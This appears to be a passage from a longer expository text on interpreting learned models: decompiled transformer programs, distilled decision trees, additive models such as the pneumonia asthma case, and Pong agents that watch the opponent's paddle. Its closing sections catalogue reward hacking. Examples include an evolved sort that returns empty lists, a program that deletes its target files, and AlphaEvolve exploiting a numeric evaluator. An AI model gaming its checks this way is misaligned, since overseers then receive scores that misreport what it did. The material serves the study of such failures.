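One of their programs solves a small lookup task. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The answer is the number that followed the same letter earlier, so for a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. The first head copies each token to the next position, which labels the 1 with *a*. The second head matches the final *a* to that label and copies the 1. The program got every test input right, and a programmer might well have written it the same way.

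### Sorting by likely positions

Friedman and colleagues also examined a learned program of about 300 lines that sorts lists of up to six digits between 0 and 4 with over 99% accuracy. A textbook RASP solution counts how many digits are smaller than each one, which gives its place in the sorted list. But "smaller than" is difficult to express when each query value can match only one key value. The learned program uses a less familiar method, combining many weak clues.

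| Output position | Digit the head searches for | Effect if the list contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | Raises the score of 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 4 | Raises the score of 4 |

For the list 4, 1, 3, 2, this head supports the right answer at positions 1 and 4. At position 2 it supports 1 when the answer is 2, and at position 3 it supports 4 when the answer is 3, so the rest of the program has to outweigh it. The head's output is still useful on average, because small digits usually end up near the start of a sorted list and large ones near the end.

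A program for the "double histogram" task uses a similar clue. For each symbol in a list, the program must output how many different symbols, including that one, occur equally often. One part of the program favours the answers 1 and 2 if the symbol occurs more than once. Short lists rarely have room for three symbols that each occur twice, but in the list 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 the correct answer is 3 for every symbol, so the clue favours wrong answers. Friedman and colleagues describe the learned solutions as a mixture of "brittle heuristics and sensible strategies".

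Training sometimes fails to find the textbook method even when the model can represent it. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer programs to reverse sequences of up to 16 tokens, which the RASP method above can do perfectly. Starting from random settings, three runs got only 23% to 24% of tokens right. The researchers then set the attention heads by hand to follow the textbook method, told the feed-forward layer which variables to read, and left training to find the rest. Accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in the third. For three of the four attention settings, starting just that one at random kept accuracy below 45% in every run. The learned method can therefore differ from the intended one because small training steps rarely reach the right combination of attention rules.

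Learned programs also tend to be long. For the seven tasks that Friedman and colleagues took from the original work on RASP, the best programs ran from 324 to 9,975 lines, or 160 to 892 after automatic simplification. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aim for shorter programs with a variant in which each variable is a single number. They test whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and they search for a formula that reproduces each feed-forward unit's outputs. The result is concise, but it is a fitted description of the trained model, whereas the Python of Friedman and colleagues is an exact translation.

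### Single tokens and whole answers

Friedman and colleagues reported the share of output tokens that were correct. Lee and colleagues also measured how often the whole answer was correct. They trained 2,160 programs, using 48 configurations for each of nine tasks and five seeds for each configuration, and selected the best program for each task.

| Task | What the program must return | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
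|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | How often each symbol occurs | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Sorting | The symbols in ascending order | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reversal | The symbols in reverse order | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Dyck-1 | Whether the brackets so far are valid, with one type of bracket | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Dyck-2 | The same, with two types | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Double histogram | How many symbols occur equally often | 98.41% | 97.45% |
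| Addition with hints | The sum, with letters that label the digits | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Frequency ranking | The different symbols, most frequent first | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | The sum of two numbers of up to two digits | 75.12% | 2.73% |

An answer with several tokens is wrong if any token is wrong, so the second figure is never higher than the first. For addition and frequency ranking, the scoring also covers the filler symbols after the end of the answer, so a program can earn credit for tokens that involve no arithmetic or ranking.

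Even a perfect score for whole answers did not guarantee a correct program. Lee and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches for inputs that break a logical rule, to find failures in both the histogram and sorting programs. The histogram program counts seven copies of the symbol 4 but outputs six because it has no label for seven. Its labels come from the training data, which contained no list with seven copies of any symbol.

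This set-up can produce faults other than the missing label. Lee and colleagues ran another model, with the same configuration but a different seed, on all 335,922 lists of one to seven symbols drawn from a set of six. It failed on 42 lists. Six of these contained seven copies of one symbol, but the other 36 contained six copies, a count for which the model did have a label.

Lee and colleagues then retrained with more varied data, in which one symbol filled much or all of the list in about 45% of the examples. All five retrained models, one for each seed, answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. They traced how seven copies of 4 now lead to the answer seven in one of these models.

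| Contribution to the score | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The count of 4s, which is 7 | 8.8 | −7.0 |
| The sum of the counts at all seven positions, which is 49 | 102.8 | 192.6 |
| Everything else | −57.2 | −117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

The count alone favours the wrong answer. The program gets the right answer, seven, because it also adds up the counts at the seven positions, and the total of 49 favours seven strongly enough to outweigh the count. A programmer would just return the count. The retrained program is therefore an alien algorithm, at least on this input, and the exhaustive check shows that it answers correctly on every list of up to seven symbols.

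The same remedy made sorting worse. The five original sorting models each failed on 4 to 20 of the 19,530 possible inputs, and training on more repeated symbols raised this to 33 to 76. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added examples displaced more varied ones. A later training mixture produced one model out of five that made no errors, but only after about 30 exploratory retraining runs.

In one error, the original sorting program returned 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 when given six copies of 3. A method that only rearranges its input could not have produced the 1, but a method that scores likely digits for each position could. Friedman and colleagues analyzed a different program, but this error is what one would expect from a program that relied on the kind of clues they found.

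### A correct count and a wrong answer

In frequency ranking, a program can give a wrong answer even when the part being examined works. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, because 4 occurs four times, 3 twice and 1 once. The best original program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced how it chose the second number. For the first two output positions, one head correctly counts four 4s. The classifier multiplies this count by a separate weight for each possible answer and adds the result to that answer's score.

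| Contribution to the score at position 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count of 4s | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, 3 would narrowly beat 4. The count lowers the score of 3 far more than that of 4, so 4 wins by a wide margin. Training may have produced these weights because the classifier uses the same ones at every output position. A high count of 4s is a good reason to put 4 first. At the second position it should make 4 less likely, and other parts of the program would have to make that correction.

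Lee and colleagues retrained this program too, with more examples in which several symbols were equally frequent. The new program returned 4, 1, 1 for the same list. At the second position it correctly counted two 3s, but this count lowered the score of 3 by 8.129 and raised the score of 1 by 2.142. The final scores were 13.771 for 1, 13.766 for 4 and 9.036 for 3, the correct answer. Overall, the share of answers that were entirely correct rose from 16.45% to 57.60%. However, the researchers had also enlarged the model and the training set and changed the test set, so the added ties may not account for all of the improvement.

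These traces are partial because each program has 96 attention and feed-forward components, and a count can feed into later components as well as the classifier. The table subtracts only a count's direct contribution to the score, which is not the same as ablating the count.

Some errors arise only when training forces the blended choices into single ones. In one addition run, the blended model got 90.50% of whole answers right at epoch 71, but the Python program extracted from it then got only 14.16% of answer digits right. On the double histogram task with enriched data, all five seeds exceeded 99.89% accuracy while their choices were still blended. Four then lost accuracy, and the final programs scored 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%. The Python program exactly describes the final model, but it may not describe the procedure that an earlier, more accurate version used.

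### From ordinary transformers to RASP

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by not changing how the model is trained. Their method translates a small transformer, similar in design to the early language model GPT-2, into their own dialect of RASP. The program starts with two variables, the token and the position. Each attention head in the first layer creates two more by averaging these over the positions it attends to, and heads in later layers do the same with every variable that exists by then. Ordinary transformers rescale their running lists by an amount that depends on the numbers in them, and the translation can reproduce the model's answers exactly only if a fixed amount works equally well.

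Every layer multiplies the number of variables. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer model therefore translated into 56 lines and a four-layer model into 16,201,616 lines.

To prune the program, Huang and colleagues attach a gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original model's. A constant replaces whatever a closed gate blocks. They begin with large groups of connections, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines. Next, they try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple rules, such as "match a key that equals the query". On at least 90% of inputs, the final program must agree with the model at every position that matters.

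Both programs for the most frequent letter shrank to the same three lines:

1. Average all the letters so far, which gives the share of each letter.
2. Use each letter's share as its score.
3. Return the letter with the highest score.

This program only compares shares with one another, and a longer string lowers them all together without changing their order. The bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues, in contrast, fails when a long list dilutes its average.

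Another program also solves the length problem, in this case for brackets. Its task is to determine which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. It averages over the whole string, but compares the results with the share of the start marker. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share indicates the string's length, which is an unusual but sound way to keep count. Another opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the string has five tokens including the marker. The difference is 2/5 and the limit is 4/5, so another opening bracket is allowed. After 23 opening and 21 closing brackets, the difference is 2/45 and the limit is 4/45, so another opening bracket is again allowed.

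The extracted sorting program is also much simpler than the one that Friedman and colleagues found. After each number it outputs, a single head gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than that one, and a feed-forward layer picks the number with the most weight. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it outputs 4, 9, 10, 15 and stops when no larger number remains. This method would skip repeated numbers, but the task never includes any. The difference between the two methods may come from the format as much as the architecture. Huang and colleagues' model writes one number at a time and can use the numbers it has already written, while the Transformer Program fills in all positions at once.

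### Which models yield programs

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as "an even number of *a*s". They counted a model as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on the longest inputs.

| | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
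|---|---|---|
| Tasks in total | 11 | 17 |
| Tasks where a model generalised | 8 | 14 |
| Tasks where a generalising model yielded a program | 8 | 9 |
| Tasks where a non-generalising model yielded a program | 0 | 0 |

This separation is less clear in a follow-up that used ten seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two of the ten models could be converted into programs, although none generalised. On copying a string in reverse, nine could be converted but only eight generalised. Failure to generalise therefore makes a model much harder, but not always impossible, to decompile.

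Decompilation is difficult partly because the program has to reproduce the model's erratic answers to long inputs. Huang and colleagues took six models that were almost perfect on training lengths but failed on longer inputs, and looked for programs that matched them on training lengths alone. They could then decompile three of the models. They still couldn't decompile the other three, so the way those models reached their correct answers was also hard to express as a short program.

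Decompilation can also fail on models that generalise, as it did for five formal languages. In these models, the rescaling of the running list mattered, so a fixed amount could not replace it. One of the languages requires the model to remember the latest of several possible instructions. According to existing theory, a closely related dialect of RASP cannot express this. A model that cannot be decompiled may therefore be using a sound algorithm that does not fit the programming language, so the failure alone is weak evidence of a shortcut.

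### What a 90% match can leave out

A program that passes the 90% rule may still disagree with the model on one input in ten, and those inputs may include every case where a shortcut fails. For example, the histogram model that failed on 42 inputs would agree with a correct counting program on 99.99% of the possible inputs. The rule would therefore accept correct code as a description of a faulty model, even if the threshold were raised to 99%.

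An extracted program can also make mistakes that the model does not. The extracted sorting program gets 90% of lists right, whereas the model it describes gets at least 97.8% right in every range of lengths. Some of the program's mistakes must therefore come from the simplification, so a reader who finds one in the code can't assume that the model shares it, although they could with a Transformer Program.

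Huang and colleagues also apply the 90% rule before the last stage of simplification, which replaces tables with simple rules. That stage changes agreement little for most programs, but it lowers agreement from 92% to 80% for one of the two interleaved majority programs and from 94% to 86% for one of the two counting programs. The most readable versions of these two programs would therefore fail the 90% rule.

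Across the published programs, standard rules replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of those that turn variables into scores and 19% of the feed-forward operations. The rest remain tables of numbers or small networks, which Huang and colleagues interpret by looking at heat maps and sample inputs. The claim that the sorting program picks the next larger number is one such interpretation. It is easier to check than an interpretation of raw weights because the table's rows and columns stand for actual numbers in the list, but a person still supplied the rule.

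## Decision trees, rules and additive models

Decision trees, rule lists and additive models can be read directly if they were learned from data in that form. Researchers also build decision trees that copy a neural network's behaviour. Like the programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from transformers, such a tree describes the network only as far as the copy is accurate.

### Reading the three forms

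Each path through a decision tree's questions ends in a leaf, which gives the prediction. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) traces a path through a tree that controls a simulated lunar lander. The answer is yes to all three questions on the path: whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, whether the angular velocity is at most 0.02, and whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.1. The tree therefore fires the main engine to slow the fall.

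The order of a rule list matters because the first rule that matches a case determines the answer. Suppose a list for pneumonia patients begins with "if the patient has cancer, the risk is high" and continues with "if the patient is under 50, the risk is low". The age rule never applies to a young patient with cancer, even though it seems to cover all young patients, because the cancer rule comes first.

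To make a prediction, an additive model finds the height of each feature's curve at the patient's value and adds up the heights. If *p* is the probability of death, then

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

where *β*₀ is a baseline and each *f* is the curve for one feature. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model of this kind on pneumonia patients. Its curve for age stays at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds a full point or more. With a baseline of −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%, these values give the following predictions when all other terms are zero.

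| Patient | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −2.2 − 0.27 = −2.47 | 8% |
| Aged 86 | −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85 | 14% |
| Aged 86, temperature above 41.5°C | −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85 | 30% |

Their most accurate version also has ten terms that each depend on a pair of features and can be shown as a heat map. The heat map for age and cancer, for example, shows that cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients.

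Decision trees, rules and additive models become hard to understand if they are large or their features have no clear meaning. Qian and colleagues' trees for the Atari game MsPacman use 16 numbers from inside an image-processing network. One test is whether F13, one of these numbers, is at most 0.81, but nobody has established what F13 measures. The published diagrams show only the top three levels of each tree, while the reported scores are for the full trees.

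### The asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Cooper et al. (1997) compared eight methods on this problem, including neural networks, rule learning and logistic regression, which is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived.)

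The rule learner was less accurate, but the researchers noticed that one of its rules predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor. Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the project's doctors nevertheless thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care, and these patients probably also sought help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

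The rule was therefore accurate about the records but dangerous for the planned use, because a system that sent low-risk patients home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that made their risk low.

Held-out accuracy could not reveal this problem because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reused has 14,199 patients, 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they go to intensive care and 25% would die if they stayed at home. The records include only the 5% death rate, so a model that predicts 5% scores better on the test set than one that predicts 25%. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would only add to the apparent evidence for the wrong model. Data on asthmatic patients who went without hospital care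 would reveal the problem, but withholding care to collect them would be unethical.

Whether the rule is a shortcut depends on what the model is for. Caruana gives the example of an insurer forecasting deaths under normal care. The insurer's model should include the asthma effect because it makes the forecast more accurate. A model for deciding admissions should estimate the risk without hospital treatment. For that purpose the rule is a shortcut, since it relies on a pattern that holds in the records but fails for patients sent home because of it.

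The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They were confident that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

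### Editing the additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. On this problem, a readable model was at least as accurate as less readable ones. The model had also learned the asthma effect, which appeared as a negative score for patients with asthma.

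An editor can correct such a model by deleting the asthma term, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a term does not shift the average score, because each term averages zero over the training patients. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing additive models, demonstrates the deletion. Deletion is a cautious correction, because it treats asthmatic patients as average when their risk without treatment is probably higher. The same demonstration smooths out a sudden rise in predicted risk between ages 81 and 87.

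The additive model also revealed patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more intensive care. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded result for a kidney-function blood test, presumably because doctors had not ordered the test for patients who seemed healthy. These findings support the team's earlier caution about the neural networks, although they come from a different model.

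The curve for heart rate exposed a problem in the data. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was zero, meaning that the rate was either normal or not measured. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so if a hospital entered a normal rate as 75 instead of zero, the prediction would depend on a part of the curve that no data support.

Deleting the asthma term may not remove the whole effect of treatment, because wheezing and chronic lung disease overlap with asthma and have their own curves, which stay in the model. Caruana advises against removing features such as asthma from the data before training. A likely reason is that the model could learn the same pattern from the overlapping features that remain.

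Whether a reader notices a problem also depends on what they expect. The asthma effect stood out because the model treated asthma as lowering risk, when doctors expect it to raise risk. If intensive care had reduced the danger of asthma without reversing it, the model would have shown a small increase in risk, and a doctor would have had little reason to object, even though the predicted risk could still have been far too low for a patient sent home.

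### Copying a network into a tree

**Distillation** trains one model to imitate another. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) distills a neural network into a decision tree. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The method, VIPER, has four steps.

1. Let the network control the system, and record each state with the action it chooses.
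2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Let the tree take control, and record which action the network would have chosen in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the collection, fit a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

Step 3 is necessary because a small mistake by the tree can lead to states that the network would never have reached. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a bad action would greatly reduce the expected future reward. The weight is *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *V*(*s*) is the future reward expected from state *s* if the network stays in control, and min *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the future reward expected after the worst available action.

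A tree distilled from a network can match the network's score and still behave differently. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Both the network and the tree earned the maximum reward in 50 test games. The researchers then used Z3, a solver, to check whether the tree could ever lose. The solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and misses the ball.

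The network did not fail from that position, so the mistake was in the tree. Bastani and colleagues fixed it by adding one question at the top of the tree, and Z3 then proved that the corrected tree never loses in their model of the game. They could not tell whether the network had other weaknesses, because networks are much harder to check this way.

Even complete agreement between two models does not show that they use the same procedure. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The resulting program chose the same amounts as the expert every time, but its first test subtracts the number of days since planting from a measure of nitrogen and compares the result with −17.5. The expert's rule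 has no such subtraction. The difference is easy to see because the expert's rule is known. If the program had been distilled from a neural network, a reader would have only the program and might assume that the network used the same test.

The share of matching actions can also be a poor guide to how well the copy performs. Qian and colleagues distilled three lunar lander agents, each trained by a different reinforcement-learning method, and measured each copy's reward as a percentage of the original agent's.

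| Training method of the agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |

The tree chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78% of states, and logistic regression did so in 73%. Yet the tree earned less than half of the agent's reward, and logistic regression earned almost twice the agent's reward. The method omits VIPER's third step and trains its copies only on states that the agent visits, which may partly explain the tree's low reward. Neither copy is a reliable account of the agent, because both behave differently enough to earn very different rewards.

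### Perfect reward without stability

In the cart-pole problem, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to do this while moving the cart to the right, then distilled the network into a decision tree. A tree with three nodes (one question and two leaves) was enough to earn the perfect reward of 200. Using the Z3 solver and a linear approximation of the physics, they proved that this tree keeps the pole close to upright for the first ten steps from any of a small range of starting states.

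Another network learned to balance the pole without having to move to the right. The tree distilled from it also earned 200, but neither the tree nor the network was **stable**. A stable controller brings the system ever closer to its goal from any nearby state. Here the goal is for the cart and pole to be at rest with the pole upright, but a controller can earn the full reward by keeping the pole above a certain height, even if the pole keeps rocking. These controllers could not be stable because they always had to push left or right with a fixed force, even when the pole was balanced.

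Bastani and colleagues discovered the difference when they tried to prove stability. Such a proof requires a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere nearby, and always falls while the controller is running. To get a controller for which one exists, they replaced the network with a standard method from control theory that calculates suitable forces from the equations of motion. The tree distilled from this method also has three nodes, but each leaf contains a formula for the force instead of a fixed push.

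This tree also earned 200, and the proof succeeded. It shows that the system returns to rest if the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity all start within 0.03 of zero. The proof also relies on an approximation of the physics, though a more accurate one. The stable and unstable trees could not be told apart by reward, since both earned 200. Distillation caused the mistake in the simplified Pong game, but it did not cause the instability here, which the original network also had.

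### Pong agents that follow the opponent

In Atari Pong, the agent controls one paddle and the game controls the other. The game's paddle follows the ball's vertical position with a slight delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the two positions, recorded every ten frames over 100,000 frames of play. An agent can therefore play well by watching the game's paddle instead of the ball.

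Delfosse and colleagues discovered an unintended strategy in Pong by reading a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that they had designed to be readable. The policy first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, then calculates relations between them, such as distances. A decision tree, distilled with VIPER from a small network, then chooses the action. In the Pong example they traced, the tree's choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

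To test this reading, they made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent continued to play. Before the change, the readable agents averaged 17.2 points out of a possible 21, and ordinary networks that play from the pixels scored 16.4. With the paddle invisible, both kinds of agent did about as badly as random play, which loses nearly every point.

The tree could only suggest a hypothesis about the ordinary networks, so the evidence about them comes from this test. But hiding a paddle also produces a screen unlike any in training, which might confuse a network for other reasons. Another version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball. Kohler and colleagues report that many agents failed in this version too.

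Earlier methods had shown less clearly how agents made their choices. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) blurred small parts of the screen to see which ones affected a Pong agent's choices. As the ball approached, the agent responded to little except its own paddle, and the researchers concluded that it had adapted too closely to one predictable opponent. Importance maps of the networks that Delfosse and colleagues studied highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked reasonable. Like attention patterns, such maps do not show how the agent uses what they highlight.

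There had been a strong hint of the problem in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021), although Delfosse and colleagues describe it as previously unknown. Neuwirth and Riley built their own version of Pong and trained agents against an opponent that always tracked the ball. The agents often won against that opponent, but they did no better than random play against a person or an opponent that tracked the ball only when it was approaching. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, and the readable policy later made that suspicion much more specific.

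Their work also suggests why agents use the paddle. Agents trained against the less predictable opponent could not learn to win until the researchers enlarged the ball, so the original ball may have been hard to see. Delfosse and colleagues also point out that the ball flickers in the Atari game. Poor visibility plausibly explains the behaviour of agents that play from pixels, but it is a less convincing explanation for the readable agents, which received object positions from the game's memory.

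The cause was easy to correct once it was known. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which scored 17.5 in the normal game and could play when the opponent was invisible. Kohler and colleagues corrected it without retraining. Their distilled Pong policy is a short Python program with six tests, one of which used the opponent's vertical position, and they replaced this with the ball's position. The edited program did as well as before in the normal game and no longer got worse when the opponent stopped moving.

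Kohler and colleagues also edited a program for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine is supposed to rescue divers. The game gives no points for collecting each diver, and the original agent rarely brought any to the surface. After the researchers added one line that sends the submarine up once it has a diver, the share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Unlike the Pong agents, which found an unreliable way to earn a suitable reward, the Seaquest agent had learned from a reward that did not match the game's stated aim.

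### Trees with a single leaf

Some of the trees that Qian and colleagues distilled contain no questions. Their tree for an A2C agent that plays MsPacman has a single leaf, which always chooses action 8, one of nine available. The tree for an A2C agent that plays RoadRunner always chooses action 4, one of 18. A tree like this could mean that distillation failed to capture a more varied policy, or that the agent always took the same action.

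The recorded games show that the single-leaf trees reflect the agents' behavior. One agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states of MsPacman, and the other chose action 4 in all 278,159 recorded states of RoadRunner. Any accurate copy of either agent's record would always choose the same action. The same distillation method produced trees with several branches for the PPO and DQN agents in both games, so it does not reduce every policy to a single leaf.

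How the agents were run may have contributed, however. An A2C agent learns a probability for each action, but the recorded games were deterministic, which normally means that the agent always takes the most probable action. An agent that gave action 8 a probability of 30% in every state, and each other action less, would produce the same records as one that gave it 100%. Its play would be more varied if it sampled its actions from those probabilities. The single-leaf trees are accurate for the agents as Qian and colleagues ran them, but may leave out much of what the networks learned.

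Qian and colleagues treat these cases as uninformative for comparing types of copy, since any copy can match a constant action. But the trees immediately show that the agents' choices in those games did not depend on the screen. The trees' 100% agreement with the recorded actions would, on its own, look like an ideal result.

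## Programs found by evolutionary and automated search

When the model is source code written by a computer search, it can also get a perfect score and still be useless. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of such results from the researchers who saw them. In one, GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs automatically, had to fix a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

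### Propose, score, keep and vary

Evolutionary searches differ in detail, but most repeat a short loop. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, used this one to search for machine-learning algorithms:

1. Remove the oldest program from the population.
2. Pick a few programs at random and find the one with the best score.
3. Copy it.
4. Change the copy at random, for example by inserting an instruction, and add it to the population.

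Newer systems use a large language model to make the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AlphaEvolve, which gives the model some of the better programs so far and prompts it for variants. A separate program, the evaluator, runs each variant and scores it.

The code that an evolutionary search produces is itself the model, but it can still be hard to understand. In AlphaEvolve's "search mode", each program has a fixed time to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, so the final object may come from a long chain of specialised programs. Georgiev and colleagues say that these programs are not easy to interpret. This matters little to someone who wants only the object. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the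 previous record, and anyone can check it without knowing how the search found it. Understanding the code matters more for a sorting program, because it has to work on lists that nobody has tested.

### Flaws in the score and shortcuts in the data

The table gives seven of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected.

| Task | What the score measured | What the search produced |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that returns an empty list |
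| Reproduce a target output | Difference from a stored target file | A program that deletes the target files |
| Repair a program within a time limit | Processor time | Programs that sleep forever |
| Design a creature that moves | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fall over |
| Design a creature that jumps | Height reached by the block that started lowest | A long pole that tips over and swings its foot into the air |
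| Brake a landing aircraft | Simulated stress on the aircraft and pilot | A force so large that the stored number rolled over to zero |
| Tell food from poison | Whether the agent ate only the food | A network that eats every other item |

In the first six cases, the score either measured the wrong thing or left out something the designers wanted, so a bad result on the tested cases could still score well. In the last case, by contrast, the network made the right choice for every item it met. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, and the network simply reversed its response after each reward or punishment. They became suspicious because the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input.

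The food network therefore used a shortcut, but the empty-list program did not, because it gave the wrong answer for every non-empty list. Researchers often call the empty-list program's kind of exploitation **reward hacking**, though some also use the term for shortcuts.

The two problems need different remedies. Presenting the items in random order was enough to stop the food shortcut. Testing the empty-list program on more lists would not help, because its output would pass the same check every time. The check has to change, for example by also requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

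Unintended solutions sometimes result from flaws in both the data and the score. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a quantity that falls as a procedure in algebraic geometry runs, which could help prove that the procedure eventually stops. Some early candidates relied on time-dependent information that the researchers had accidentally left in the input, such as the number of certain objects created so far. The negative of a growing count always falls, whether or not the procedure ever stops. The researchers responded by requiring identical inputs to give identical outputs.

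Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from across machine learning. Because both collections favor surprising results, they show that many kinds of search produce such results, but not how often.

### Thompson's chip

An evolved design can be fully specified and still be hard to explain. Adrian Thompson described the best-known example in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a 10-by-10 block of cells on a reconfigurable chip, where each cell can perform a simple logic function and connect to its neighbours. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the signal, but Thompson did not provide one. The search loaded each candidate onto a real chip and scored it by how much its average output voltage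 differed between the two tones. After several thousand generations, the output was steadily high for one tone and steadily low for the other.

Thompson then held cells at constant values, a form of ablation, to find out which ones the circuit needed. Most made no difference, but a few were needed even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. Thompson suggested that they influenced the rest of the circuit through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's configuration lists only logic functions and connections, so nobody could discover such an effect by reading it.

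The circuit also worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. The search had scored every candidate on one small area of silicon, so the circuit could depend on that area's peculiarities. This resembles a shortcut learned from data that varies too little, except that here the hardware varied too little.

### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Their first problem concerned how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its total area. The score was the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1, which mathematicians had already proved cannot exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

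Suppose, for example, that an evaluator estimates the area under a curve from its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A curve that is zero at those points and tall between them appears to have no area. If the score divides by the estimated area, it can become arbitrarily large. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose areas a computer can calculate exactly. In a later problem about points and lines, they restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes, so that rounding could not affect whether a point counted as lying on a line.

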